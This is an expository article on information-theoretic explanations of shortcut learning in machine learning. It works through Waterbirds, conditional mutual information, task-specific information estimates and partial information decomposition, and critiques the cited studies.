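# Information-theoretic accounts of why shortcuts make a task easier to learn

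## Shortcuts, intended cues and how information is counted

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its predictions on a cue that tracks the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people later use the model. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass beneath them does well on ordinary farm photographs and badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty in bits, offers several explanations of why models learn shortcuts. These explanations start from the observation that a predictive cue removes much of the uncertainty about the answer, which leaves less for the rest of the input to remove. It is harder to establish whether this observation explains the failure.

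Later papers generally take the term "shortcut" from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Researchers had already studied the phenomenon as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

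A toy example from the same paper shows why an ordinary benchmark misses the problem. The training images contain stars, always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, always at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new test images with the same arrangement, so testing on them doesn't reveal which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the accuracy of their small network fell to chance because it had learned location. In a companion essay, The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), three of the same researchers point out that shape and location were both valid rules under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to settle on shape.

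Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to the rule. Here it refers to the cue that the rule uses, because a cue is a variable with probabilities, which makes information easier to count. The shortcut (S) is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is meant to work. The intended cue (C) is the part of the input that the designers want the model to use. In the toy example, S is location and C is shape. Many papers call C the core feature.

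### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that puts the shortcut under the experimenter's control. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The task is to say which of the two the bird is. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the resulting counts:

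| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues further trained a standard image network, already trained on other photographs, on these 4,795 images until it classified all of them correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each of the four groups weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

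For comparison, a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on that weighted average and 0% on both groups where bird and background disagree. So the trained network had learned something about birds, but it did little better than chance on at least one kind of image. After only one pass through the training images, Sagawa and colleagues measured 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to what the background alone would give.

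The 240 mismatched images matter a great deal. With a somewhat different training recipe, Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% on the worst group when they trained on the full set and 33.4% when they left the mismatched images out. Broad training evidently does not remove the problem by itself. They also tried large general-purpose models that had no training on this dataset. CLIP, which matches images to captions, reached 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and written instructions, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and did significantly worse without that instruction.

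### Predictivity and availability

In Waterbirds, the network relies on the background even though the bird is the more reliable cue, so reliability alone cannot determine which cue a model uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. *Predictivity* is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a given learner can extract the cue from the input. A lake fills most of the picture and has a simple colour and texture, whereas the features that identify a grebe are small and vary with its pose. In the paper's experiments, models could rely on a less predictive cue if it was available enough.

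A cue's availability depends on both the cue and the learner. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because its design applies the same small filters all over the image. The data would have been the same, and location would have been just as predictive.

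A cue's predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the label rose, so a cue may become available partly because it is very predictive.

Still, the distinction is needed before counting any information, because the standard measures capture only predictivity. They depend only on how often cues and labels occur together. If the part of each image that shows the bird were encrypted in a way that a key could undo, the scrambled pixels would carry exactly as many bits about the label as before, but a network would find them far harder to extract.

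### Why the training loss is a count of bits

If a fair coin decides whether each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", the image doesn't help predict the label. Writing down 1,000 such labels takes 1,000 binary digits, one per label, and no scheme uses fewer on average.

Now let a classifier try. For each image it outputs a probability for each label, and the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, charges it

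loss = −log₂ q(correct label),

where q is the probability that it gave to the label that turned out to be correct. The best it can do against a fair coin is to say one half each time, and −log₂ ½ is 1. The loss is 1 bit per label, the same figure as before.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents the general case as a message between two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the images and the model, but only Alice has the labels. She can send them with a code that gives short codewords to labels the model considers likely and long ones to labels it considers unlikely. The length of her message in bits is the sum of −log₂ q over all the labels, where q is the probability the model gives each label. This sum is the classifier's total cross-entropy loss, so a model that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter. A single label can take a fraction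 of a bit because a good code packs many labels together.

Overconfidence increases the loss. If the classifier gives 90% to "waterbird" on every image when the label is still a fair coin flip, the loss is 0.15 bits for each waterbird label and 3.32 bits for each landbird label. The average is 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits more than if the classifier had given each label 50%. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss in the same way, into the uncertainty that the input leaves in the label, which no model can remove, and the excess loss caused by a particular model's inaccurate probabilities.

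Information is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is the natural logarithm. Most training software uses nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. An untrained classifier on a balanced two-class task therefore typically shows a loss near 0.69 nats, which is 1 bit.

### Four measures

*Entropy* is the average cost of a label Y under the best possible code, for someone who knows how common each label is and nothing more:

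H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and the entropy approaches zero as one side becomes certain.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known. It is the average of the label's entropy at each value of X, weighted by how often that value occurs. It is a lower bound on the expected cross-entropy loss of any classifier whose only input is X.

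*Mutual information* is the difference that seeing X makes:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

*Conditional mutual information* is the difference that one cue makes to someone who already has another. For the intended cue and the shortcut,

I(Y;C|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S).

The last two can be very different. If C and S were exact copies of each other and each determined a balanced binary label, either one alone would supply 1 bit, and the other would then add nothing. Conditional mutual information is the natural tool for thinking about shortcuts because it accounts for what the learner already has.

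### A running example

Only 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds, so the label has an entropy of about 0.78 bits. A simplified version with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds makes the arithmetic easier, because the label then has an entropy of 1 bit. In this version, the bird, C, always gives the correct label, and the background, S, agrees with the label in 95% of the images of each class. Out of 1,000 training images, 475 show waterbirds on water, 475 show landbirds on land, 25 show waterbirds on land, and 25 show landbirds on water. When the model is deployed, the backgrounds are random, so S agrees with the label half the time and provides no information about it.

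Some values follow at once. The entropy of the label, H(Y), is 1 bit. Since the bird settles the label, H(Y|C) is zero and I(Y;C) is the full 1 bit. The background then has nothing to add for anyone who can already identify the bird: I(Y;S|C) = 0. (Under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) such a background would not even count as spurious, since that definition requires the spurious feature to add something in training that the core feature lacks.)

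The assumption that C is always right is an idealisation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were evidently wrong. The idealisation is still useful because it rules out the easy explanation that a model uses the background for information the bird doesn't provide. In the running example, a model gains nothing by combining the two cues, because the bird already provides any information about the label that the background does.

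### Two questions

One question is whether a shortcut S lowers the information that a learner still needs from the intended cue C. Comparing I(Y;C|S) with I(Y;C) answers it. The result depends only on the probabilities in the training data, so it is the same for every learner.

The other question is whether that reduction explains why the trained model relies on the shortcut. This depends on the training procedure, so a table of probabilities can't settle it. The reduction can help explain the reliance if the network learns the background first. Geirhos and colleagues remark that cross-entropy loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and a network that has already removed most of the loss by using the background has little to gain from the bird. But if the network had learned the bird first, it would have had nothing to gain from the background. On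 the bit count alone, the bird is the better cue to start with, so something other than the bit count has to explain why the network learns the background first.

The answers diverge in both directions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on data with one perfect cue and one shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Given the perfect cue, the shortcut added zero bits of information about the label. The training loss fell almost to zero, but the classifier scored below chance when the shortcut's relation to the label was reversed.

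The Waterbirds runs without mismatched images show the opposite. In that training set the background determines the label, so the bird adds zero bits of information about the label once the background is known. Roder and Schweighofer measured 68.4% accuracy over the whole test set and 33.4% on the worst group, but a classifier that used only the background could not produce both figures. It would give the same answers for both kinds of bird on a given background, so its accuracies on the two would add up to 100%. If no group fell below 33.4%, none could rise above 66.6%, and neither could the average. The measured average is only slightly above that limit, but the network still seems to have used the birds to some extent, probably because it had already learned features from other photographs.

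## How much of the label is left once the shortcut is known

A learner that can already read the background of a bird photograph has less to gain from the bird. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact amount. It splits the information that two cues jointly carry about a label into the part that one cue supplies and the part that the other then adds:

I(Y;S,C) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;C|S).

The identity follows from writing the left side as H(Y) − H(Y|S,C). Subtracting and adding H(Y|S) gives [H(Y) − H(Y|S)] + [H(Y|S) − H(Y|S,C)], and the brackets are the two terms on the right.

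In the running example the left side is 1 bit, because the bird settles the label. A water background makes "waterbird" 95% likely and a land background makes it 5% likely, so the uncertainty that remains after a look at the background is

H(Y|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits.

The background therefore supplies 0.714 bits of information about the label, and the bird can add only the remaining 0.286. Without the background, the bird would supply the full bit. In this sense, the shortcut reduces the information the intended cue adds by 71%.

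The sum works out neatly because C always predicts the label correctly, so H(Y|S,C) is zero and I(Y;C|S) equals H(Y|S), the remaining label entropy. H(Y|S) is the most any cue can add, and a less reliable intended cue would add less.

The chain rule also works with the intended cue first, and the order can change how much information is attributed to each cue. Wang, Gales and Raina (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks*, split the information between a text and a classifier's output into the part due to meaning and the part that wording adds once the meaning is fixed. To vary the wording alone, they had ChatGPT 3.5 write eight paraphrases of each text at different reading levels. For sentiment classification, meaning accounted for more than 80% of the total on every dataset. But a split that starts with meaning counts everything that meaning and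 wording share as meaning, so a high share for meaning doesn't rule out a shortcut in the wording. In the running example, the same order attributes 100% to the bird, even though the background is a very good shortcut. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which systems could identify a text's sentiment from its stopwords alone (common words such as "the" and "to").

### Shortcuts of different strength

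The same calculation for other levels of agreement between background and label gives:

| Images in which S agrees with the label | Supplied by S (bits) | Left for C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The information a shortcut gives about the label doesn't grow in proportion to its accuracy. When two labels are equally likely, a cue that is right 75% of the time is halfway between guessing and certainty, yet it supplies less than a fifth of a bit. Raising accuracy by only four points, from 95% to 99%, removes 72% of the uncertainty that remained at 95%.

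The bottom row can occur in real data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used corpus of 44,898 real and fake news articles, each with a subject field. A logistic regression given only this field scored 100%, so the article text adds zero bits of information about the label for a learner with access to the field.

The remaining entropy is an average over images that contribute very unequally. In the running example, a model that always assigns 95% probability to the class that matches the background has a loss of 0.074 bits on each of the 950 matching images and 4.32 bits on each of the 50 mismatched ones. The totals are 70 bits and 216 bits, so 5% of the images account for three quarters of the remaining loss. Removing the mismatched images, as Roder and Schweighofer did in Waterbirds, moves the task from the second row of the table to the last.

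Averaging over a dataset can also hide a strong shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) paired each of several actors' names in film reviews with one sentiment during training. When such a name appeared in just 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every test review wrong in which the true sentiment differed from the one paired with the actor. If the classes are balanced and the name determines the label wherever it appears, it removes 1 bit of label uncertainty from 1% of reviews, or 0.01 bits per review on average. That leaves 99% of the label information to learn across the dataset, but none for the reviews that contain the name, which is where the classifier failed. The argument about remaining entropy can therefore hold for individual examples that contain a shortcut even when the shortcut barely changes the dataset average.

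### When one cue makes another worth more

Knowing one cue can also increase the information that another adds. Suppose S and C are two fair coins and the label Y is 1 exactly when they differ (XOR). Either coin alone leaves the label at fifty-fifty, so I(Y;C) = 0. Once S is known, C determines the label, so I(Y;C|S) = 1. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) gives XOR as an example of synergy, the information that cues provide only in combination. Negation in a review is a rough equivalent. Its presence alone may indicate little about the review's sentiment, but it reverses what "good" or "bad" indicates.

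Knowing the shortcut S can make C more informative even when S predicts the label on its own, which it doesn't in XOR. If the label is 1 only when both coins come up heads, it has 0.811 bits of entropy, and each coin alone supplies 0.311 of them. Knowing S lowers the uncertainty about the label from 0.811 to 0.5 bits. C can supply all of the remaining 0.5 bits, so its contribution rises from 0.311 to 0.5.

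What decides the direction is how the two cues relate to each other. Conditional mutual information can also be written from the side of the cue:

I(Y;C|S) = H(C|S) − H(C|S,Y).

If S and C are independent given the label, the last term, H(C|S,Y), equals H(C|Y). Since H(C|S) is at most H(C), knowing S cannot raise the contribution of C. If S and C are independent overall, H(C|S) equals H(C). Since the last term is at most H(C|Y), knowing S then cannot lower the contribution of C.

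Because the coins are independent overall, knowing one can only increase the information the other gives about the label, which is the opposite of what the shortcut argument needs. In the running example the label fixes C, so bird and background are independent given the label, and the argument holds. It holds whenever the intended cue determines the label, because C alone then supplies all of H(Y) and can add only H(Y|S) once the shortcut is known.

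The interaction information, I(Y;C) − I(Y;C|S), summarizes the effect in a single number. It is 0.714 in the running example, −1 for XOR and −0.189 for the two heads. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain that it can be negative because it mixes redundancy between cues with synergy. A value near zero may therefore mean that neither is present or that the two cancel.

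### Task-specific information

In a synthetic task the probabilities are known. In a real dataset someone has to estimate them, and Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, propose a cheap way to do it for text. They train two classifiers. A control model sees only a few shortcut features, and a full model sees the whole text, shortcuts included. Their measure is the difference between the two cross-entropy losses on held-out data:

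task-specific information ≈ loss of the control model − loss of the full model.

Each loss is an estimate of a conditional entropy, so the difference estimates H(Y|S) − H(Y|X), where X is the whole text.

Zhu and colleagues chose shortcut features that a simple script can compute. These included the number of punctuation marks divided by the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the share of tokens that are stopwords, not counting negations such as "no" and "weren't". For the pair "You have access to the facts. The facts are accessible to you.", these are 2/14 and 8/14. For tasks with two sentences, they also tried lexical overlap, the number of tokens the sentences share relative to the length of each. The control model was a small neural network. The full model was the best of the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were standard pretrained language models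 at the time.

The measurements cover four English datasets. The labels in MNLI show whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Those in IMDB and Yelp show whether a review is positive or negative, and those in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) show whether two questions mean the same thing. The results are in nats. The last column divides the figure for punctuation and stopwords by the largest value possible with that number of labels.

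| Dataset | Accuracy of full model | Beyond punctuation and stopwords | Beyond these and lexical overlap | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 85% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 62% |
| IMDB | 92% | 0.43 | – | 62% |
| Yelp | 97% | 0.41 | – | 59% |
| QQP | 89% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 45% |

Zhu and colleagues report that MNLI involves about 2.2 times as much task-specific information as QQP. Part of that gap comes from the number of labels. As they note, the measure cannot exceed the logarithm of that number, which is 1.10 nats for MNLI's three labels and 0.69 nats for the two labels of the other tasks. When each value is divided by its limit, MNLI no longer exceeds IMDB, and it exceeds QQP by a factor of only about 1.4.

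Comparing the two middle columns is more informative than reading either alone, because adding lexical overlap to the control features changes only the control loss, so any flaw in the full model cancels out. By the chain rule, the drop between the columns is the information that overlap adds to punctuation and stopwords, about 0.04 nats for MNLI and 0.08 for QQP. Overlap probably helps more on QQP because questions with the same meaning tend to share words. Shared words are therefore partly legitimate evidence that two questions match, which makes it debatable whether overlap should be called a shortcut.

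The measure doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' further conclusion that neural models rely more on punctuation and stopwords in QQP than in MNLI. The full model's loss measures how well it predicts the labels, whatever cues it uses. The difference between the two losses can be low because the shortcut features are informative or because the full model is poor, and the paper tabulates only the differences, not the losses themselves.

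### How good the estimate is

Any trained classifier has a somewhat higher expected loss than the conditional entropy it is meant to estimate. The measured difference is therefore the true difference plus the control model's excess loss minus the full model's, so a weak control model raises the result and a weak full model lowers it.

Zhu and colleagues checked how large the excess might be on 1,190 synthetic datasets whose conditional entropy they could calculate exactly. Each dataset had between 2 and 10 binary inputs, and the label was either the sum of the inputs or their logical AND, with some random noise. A small network with default settings came within 0.04 nats of the true entropy on 1,184 of the datasets. The researchers therefore ignore the excess in their results.

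The test is a fair check of the control model, which also has only a few simple inputs. It is weak evidence about the full model, because fitting a function of ten binary inputs is far easier than judging whether one English sentence follows from another. The paper's experiments with smaller training sets suggest that the full model's excess loss can matter. As the training set shrank, the full model's loss rose faster than the control model's. The MNLI estimate began to fluctuate at a quarter of the original training set size, while the other estimates stayed fairly stable down to about 5%. The entropies don't depend on the number of training examples, so these changes reflect how well the models learned.

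Zhu and colleagues also tried an existing entropy estimator that works directly on the data. Its values differed greatly from the losses, and some of its estimates of mutual information were negative, although mutual information cannot be negative. So the estimator could neither confirm nor refute the results.

The figures in the table therefore depend on the models of 2021 as well as the datasets. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a better full model would raise the estimate because its loss would be lower. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the best model available.

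### Two assumptions that conflict

A bigger problem is how Zhu and colleagues interpret the difference H(Y|S) − H(Y|X). If the text consists of S and C, this difference is I(Y;C|S), the information that the intended cue adds to the shortcut. They equate it with I(Y;C), the information that the intended cue carries on its own. In the running example, I(Y;C|S) is 0.286 bits and I(Y;C) is 1 bit.

To get from one to the other, the paper assumes that S and C are independent. Its derivation also starts from a formula that holds only if they are independent given the label. With both assumptions in place, the formula becomes

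p(Y|S,C) = p(Y|S) p(Y|C) / p(Y),

and the two quantities are indeed equal. This is what the inequalities for the coins and the birds would lead one to expect: if knowing S can neither raise nor lower the contribution of C, it must leave it unchanged.

For a label with two values, however, the assumptions leave at least one of the cues with no information at all. Let π be the overall probability that the label is 1, strictly between 0 and 1. Let a be that probability given some value of S, and b the same given some value of C. By the formula, the probability of label 1 given both values is ab/π, and the probability of label 0 is (1−a)(1−b)/(1−π). The two must add up to 1:

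ab/π + (1−a)(1−b)/(1−π) = 1.

Multiplying by π(1−π) and collecting terms leaves

(a − π)(b − π) = 0.

Since S and C are independent, every value of S occurs with every value of C, and the equation has to hold for all these pairs. For S to be a shortcut, at least one of its values must shift the probability of the label away from π. But then b = π for every value of C, so the intended cue doesn't predict the label.

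Geiger and Heckerman (1993) state this result in *Dependence and Relevance* for the case where all the variables are binary, and credit it to Dawid and Pearl. *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) lists the underlying property as singleton-transitivity. The algebra above needs only the label to be binary, so it applies to IMDB, Yelp and QQP whatever values the text features take.

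The result need not hold for MNLI, which has three labels. Geiger and Heckerman show that it fails for a variable with four values, for example when the label is the pair of outcomes from two fair coin tosses. The tosses are independent both overall and given the label, and each supplies one of the label's two bits. With three labels, a shortcut could still shift probability between "follows" and "contradicts" while the intended cue only separates "neither" from the other two. But that would be a strange account of MNLI, since the meaning of the two sentences is supposed to determine all three labels. If the intended cue C determines the label, overall independence is enough to rule out a shortcut, because anything independent of C is also independent of the label. A shortcut can then predict the label only by being correlated with C, as the lakes in Waterbirds are correlated with the ducks.

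The synthetic check tests whether a network's loss comes close to the conditional entropy. Its inputs aren't divided into a shortcut and an intended cue, so it doesn't test any of the claims above.

### What the difference of losses still measures

The subtraction is valid without either assumption. The shortcut features are computed from the text, so H(Y|S) − H(Y|X) is exactly I(Y;X|S), the information that the rest of the text adds for someone who already has the shortcut features. The table gives this quantity, up to the errors of the two models, and it is the one that matters for the argument about shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues read their measure this way when they explain that it reaches zero if the shortcuts suffice for the task. The difference does not measure how much linguistic knowledge the task would require if the shortcuts were absent. For example, if the background predicted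 the label perfectly, the difference would be zero even though the bird would still carry the full bit.

The name "task-specific information" does not seem to have caught on, but the same subtraction appears elsewhere. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes conditional probing, a 2021 method that measures what a deeper layer of a language model adds to its word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The method compares a small classifier that uses only the embeddings with another that uses both the embeddings and the deeper layer. Deeper layers contributed more than researchers had thought from testing each layer separately. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022) measures how much information a particular kind of model can extract from transformed versions of the input, and compares the results to find accidental cues in language benchmarks.

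All such comparisons depend on which features the control model includes, because everything left out counts as remaining information, including shortcuts that nobody listed. In the fake news corpus, the remaining information is zero if the control features include the subject field, but the text appears to contain plenty if they don't. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* withheld the subject field and also removed duplicate articles and a tag that gave away the source, yet a classifier trained on the text lost only 1.21 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Its performance stayed close to the ceiling, and varying the vocabulary size by a factor of 35 made little difference. The paper attributes the remaining signal to a general difference in style between the real and fake articles. If the control model had no features for style, nearly all of that signal would be counted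 as knowledge about fake news.

One way around the problem is to give the control model everything except the intended cue. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) does this for benchmarks that ask questions about images. It trains a classifier on the non-visual part of the test set, tests it on held-out questions, and scores each question by how well it can be answered without the image. No one has to guess in advance which patterns in the questions are exploitable. The method works because the image and the question are separate inputs. In a film review, however, the intended cue and the shortcut are made of the same words. Zhu and colleagues concede that even their stopwords are disputable, since a word such as "I" or "they" also identifies who is involved.

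## Splitting label information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits about the label the intended cue adds once the shortcut is known, but it doesn't separate the bits that the intended cue carries by itself from those that appear only when a learner combines both cues. Measuring ordinary mutual information for each cue and for the pair can't separate them either.

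Suppose a label has four classes, one for each outcome of two fair coin flips. In a "divided" dataset, cue S shows the first flip and cue C shows the second. In an "encrypted" dataset, both cues show the first flip. S also contains a key, which is a third random flip, and C also records whether the second flip matches the key. In both datasets, each cue alone supplies 1 bit about the label, and the pair supplies 2. The cues supply different bits in the divided dataset. In the encrypted dataset, they supply the same bit, and the other can be recovered only by combining them. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a method for distinguishing such cases.

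The method goes back to Williams and Beer's 2010 paper. For two cues, partial information decomposition divides the label information into four parts, none of them negative:

I(Y;S,C) = Uni(S) + Uni(C) + Red + Syn.

Uni(S) is unique information, which S carries and C does not, and Uni(C) is the reverse. Red is the redundant information that either cue can supply, and Syn is the synergistic information that only the pair can supply. The parts must also add up for each cue alone:

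I(Y;S) = Uni(S) + Red
I(Y;C) = Uni(C) + Red.

It follows that I(Y;C|S) = Uni(C) + Syn, so the bits that the intended cue adds to the shortcut can be unique to the cue or synergistic, meaning available only from the cue and the shortcut together. The interaction information is Red − Syn, which is zero for both coin datasets.

These are three equations for four unknowns, so defining any one part fixes the rest (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, *Quantifying Unique Information*, 2014). Classical information theory doesn't supply that definition, and researchers have started from different parts. *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information* (2024) starts from the information present in at least one of the cues and derives synergy from it. *Continuity and Additivity Properties* (2022) notes that researchers have proposed several decompositions, not all of which meet every proposed requirement.

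### A minimum over joint distributions

Halder and colleagues use the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues:

Uni(S) = min I_Q(Y;S|C).

Here Q is a joint distribution of the label and both cues, and I_Q is the conditional mutual information under Q. The minimum is over every Q in which S and C each have the same joint distribution with the label as in the data, so Q can differ from the data only in how the two cues occur together.

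The reasoning is that unique information should depend on how each cue relates to the label, whereas synergy depends on how the cues combine. The observed I(Y;S|C) contains both. Minimising it over the ways the cues could combine, while holding each cue's relation to the label fixed, removes the synergy and leaves the unique part. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it reliably when the cues take a modest number of values.

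For the XOR label from the previous section, which is 1 exactly when two coins differ, neither coin alone predicts the label, so we can choose a Q that makes all three variables independent. The minimum is then zero, so there is no unique information and the whole bit is synergy. If the label is instead 1 only when both coins come up heads, each coin has the same relation to the label, so we can choose a Q that makes one coin a copy of the other. The copy adds no information, so the unique information is again zero. The redundant part is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits, and subtracting the synergy from the redundancy gives −0.189 bits, the same value as the interaction information.

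Under this definition, two cues have redundant information if one could replace the other as a predictor of the label, even if the cues are uncorrelated. This is why two independent coins have some redundant information.

### Blackwell sufficiency

An older idea from statistical decision theory makes "stand in for" precise. C is *Blackwell sufficient* with respect to S if processing C, possibly with added random noise, can produce a substitute that has the same relation to the label as S does. For each class, the substitute must be right and wrong about the label as often as S is, but it need not match S on every image.

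Suppose the bird photographs are so blurred that the bird indicates the right class only 90% of the time, while the background is still right 95% of the time. One can imitate the bird's signal by randomly reversing the class indicated by the background in one image out of 18, which lowers the accuracy from 95% to 90%. Adding noise to the bird's signal cannot raise its accuracy from 90% to 95%. The background is therefore Blackwell sufficient with respect to the bird, but not vice versa.

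For balanced classes, the blurred bird supplies 0.531 bits about the label and the background supplies 0.714. All of the bird's information is redundant, so Uni(C) is zero and Uni(S) is the remaining 0.183 bits. The bird can still help once the background is known. If the two cues err independently within each class, looking at the bird as well lowers the remaining uncertainty from 0.286 to 0.171 bits. Under the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues, this 0.115-bit reduction is synergy.

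### Unique information as a measure of spuriousness

Halder and colleagues propose Uni(S) as a measure of how spurious a dataset is, once someone has divided each image into core and shortcut features. Their main theorem is that Uni(S) is zero exactly when the core features are Blackwell sufficient with respect to the shortcut. If Uni(S) is positive, no processing of the core features can replace the shortcut as a predictor, and they conclude that a model must therefore use the shortcut.

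Uni(S) also provably has some properties that a measure of this kind should have. It cannot exceed I(Y;S), so a background unrelated to the label scores zero. Adding features to the shortcut cannot lower the score, and adding features to the core cannot raise it.

The paper describes a shortcut with high unique information as "more informative" than the core features, but positive unique information alone doesn't imply that. A background that determines the label in a tenth of the images and is useless in the others supplies only 0.1 bits, compared with 0.531 for the blurred bird. The background still has some unique information, because the blurred bird is right only 90% of the time and no processing of it can make the label certain.

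The running example exposes a more serious difficulty. The bird always gives the correct label, so I(Y;S|C) is zero. That quantity equals Uni(S) + Syn, and since neither part can be negative, both must be zero. The remaining values follow from the equations for each cue alone:

| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique to the background | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.714 |
| Unique to the bird | 0.286 |
| Synergistic | 0 |

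Any decomposition with non-negative parts that satisfies the equations gives these numbers, however it defines unique information. Blackwell's criterion gives the same result, because someone who can see the bird can choose a background that matches it 95% of the time.

The proposed measure thus indicates no spuriousness in the running example, although Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 60% on the dataset that the example simplifies. The measure also doesn't reflect the shortcut's strength. As long as the bird determines the label, the background's unique information is zero whether the background agrees with the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. The redundant part rises from 0 to 1 bit as this agreement increases. The theorem is correct about which cues a model needs for the best possible prediction, but a model can still rely on a cue that it doesn't need.

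### The Waterbirds experiments

Halder and colleagues nevertheless estimated a positive value on real images. Their estimator first uses a mask to separate the bird from the background. Raw images have too many possible values to tabulate their probabilities, so the estimator then compresses each part with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code. The autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error plus a second loss that pulls the codes into clusters, and the estimator replaces each bird and each background with its cluster. It then counts how often each combination of bird cluster, background cluster and label occurs to get a joint distribution, and standard software computes the four parts from that distribution.

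Halder and colleagues applied this to four versions of Waterbirds. The unbalanced version has the usual match between birds and backgrounds, while the balanced version has equal numbers of images for all four combinations of bird type and background. In the other two versions, every bird appears on a mixture of land and water. "Addition" sums a whole land image and a whole water image, and "concatenation" joins half of one to half of the other. They further trained ResNet-50, an image network already trained on other photographs, on each version. They tested the networks trained on mixed backgrounds on ordinary, unmixed images.

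| Training data | Unique to background | Unique to bird | Redundant | Synergistic | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.16693 | <0.00001 | 0.00568 | 0.01837 | 29.8% |
| Balanced | 0.00013 | 0.00909 | 0.00264 | 0.02325 | 86.6% |
| Addition | 0.00010 | 0.00530 | 0.00038 | 0.01562 | 89.9% |
| Concatenation | 0.00007 | 0.00549 | 0.00016 | 0.01404 | 93.0% |

The background's unique information dominates in the unbalanced data and almost vanishes in the other versions, where worst-group accuracy is roughly three times as high. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks fit this pattern. In the examples that Halder and colleagues show, the background stood out after training on unbalanced data and the bird stood out after training on balanced data.

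This supports the view that breaking the link between background and label improves accuracy on the worst group. It is much weaker evidence that unique information is the right way to measure that link. Balancing and mixing both remove most of the background's information about the label, so every part that depends on that information has to shrink. Plain mutual information between background and label, which is the sum of the background's unique part and the redundant part, ranks the four versions of Waterbirds in the same order.

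Comparisons between datasets go less well. Halder and colleagues also used Dominoes, a synthetic dataset in which each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. The task is to tell cars from trucks, and the digit is the shortcut. They made two versions with different degrees of bias:

| Unbalanced dataset | Unique to shortcut | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.8% |
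| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% |

Waterbirds has the lowest spuriousness value and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy. Dominoes 1.0 has nearly the same spuriousness value, yet its worst-group accuracy is 61 points higher. So the amount of unique information doesn't indicate how badly a network will do, at least across datasets with different kinds of images.

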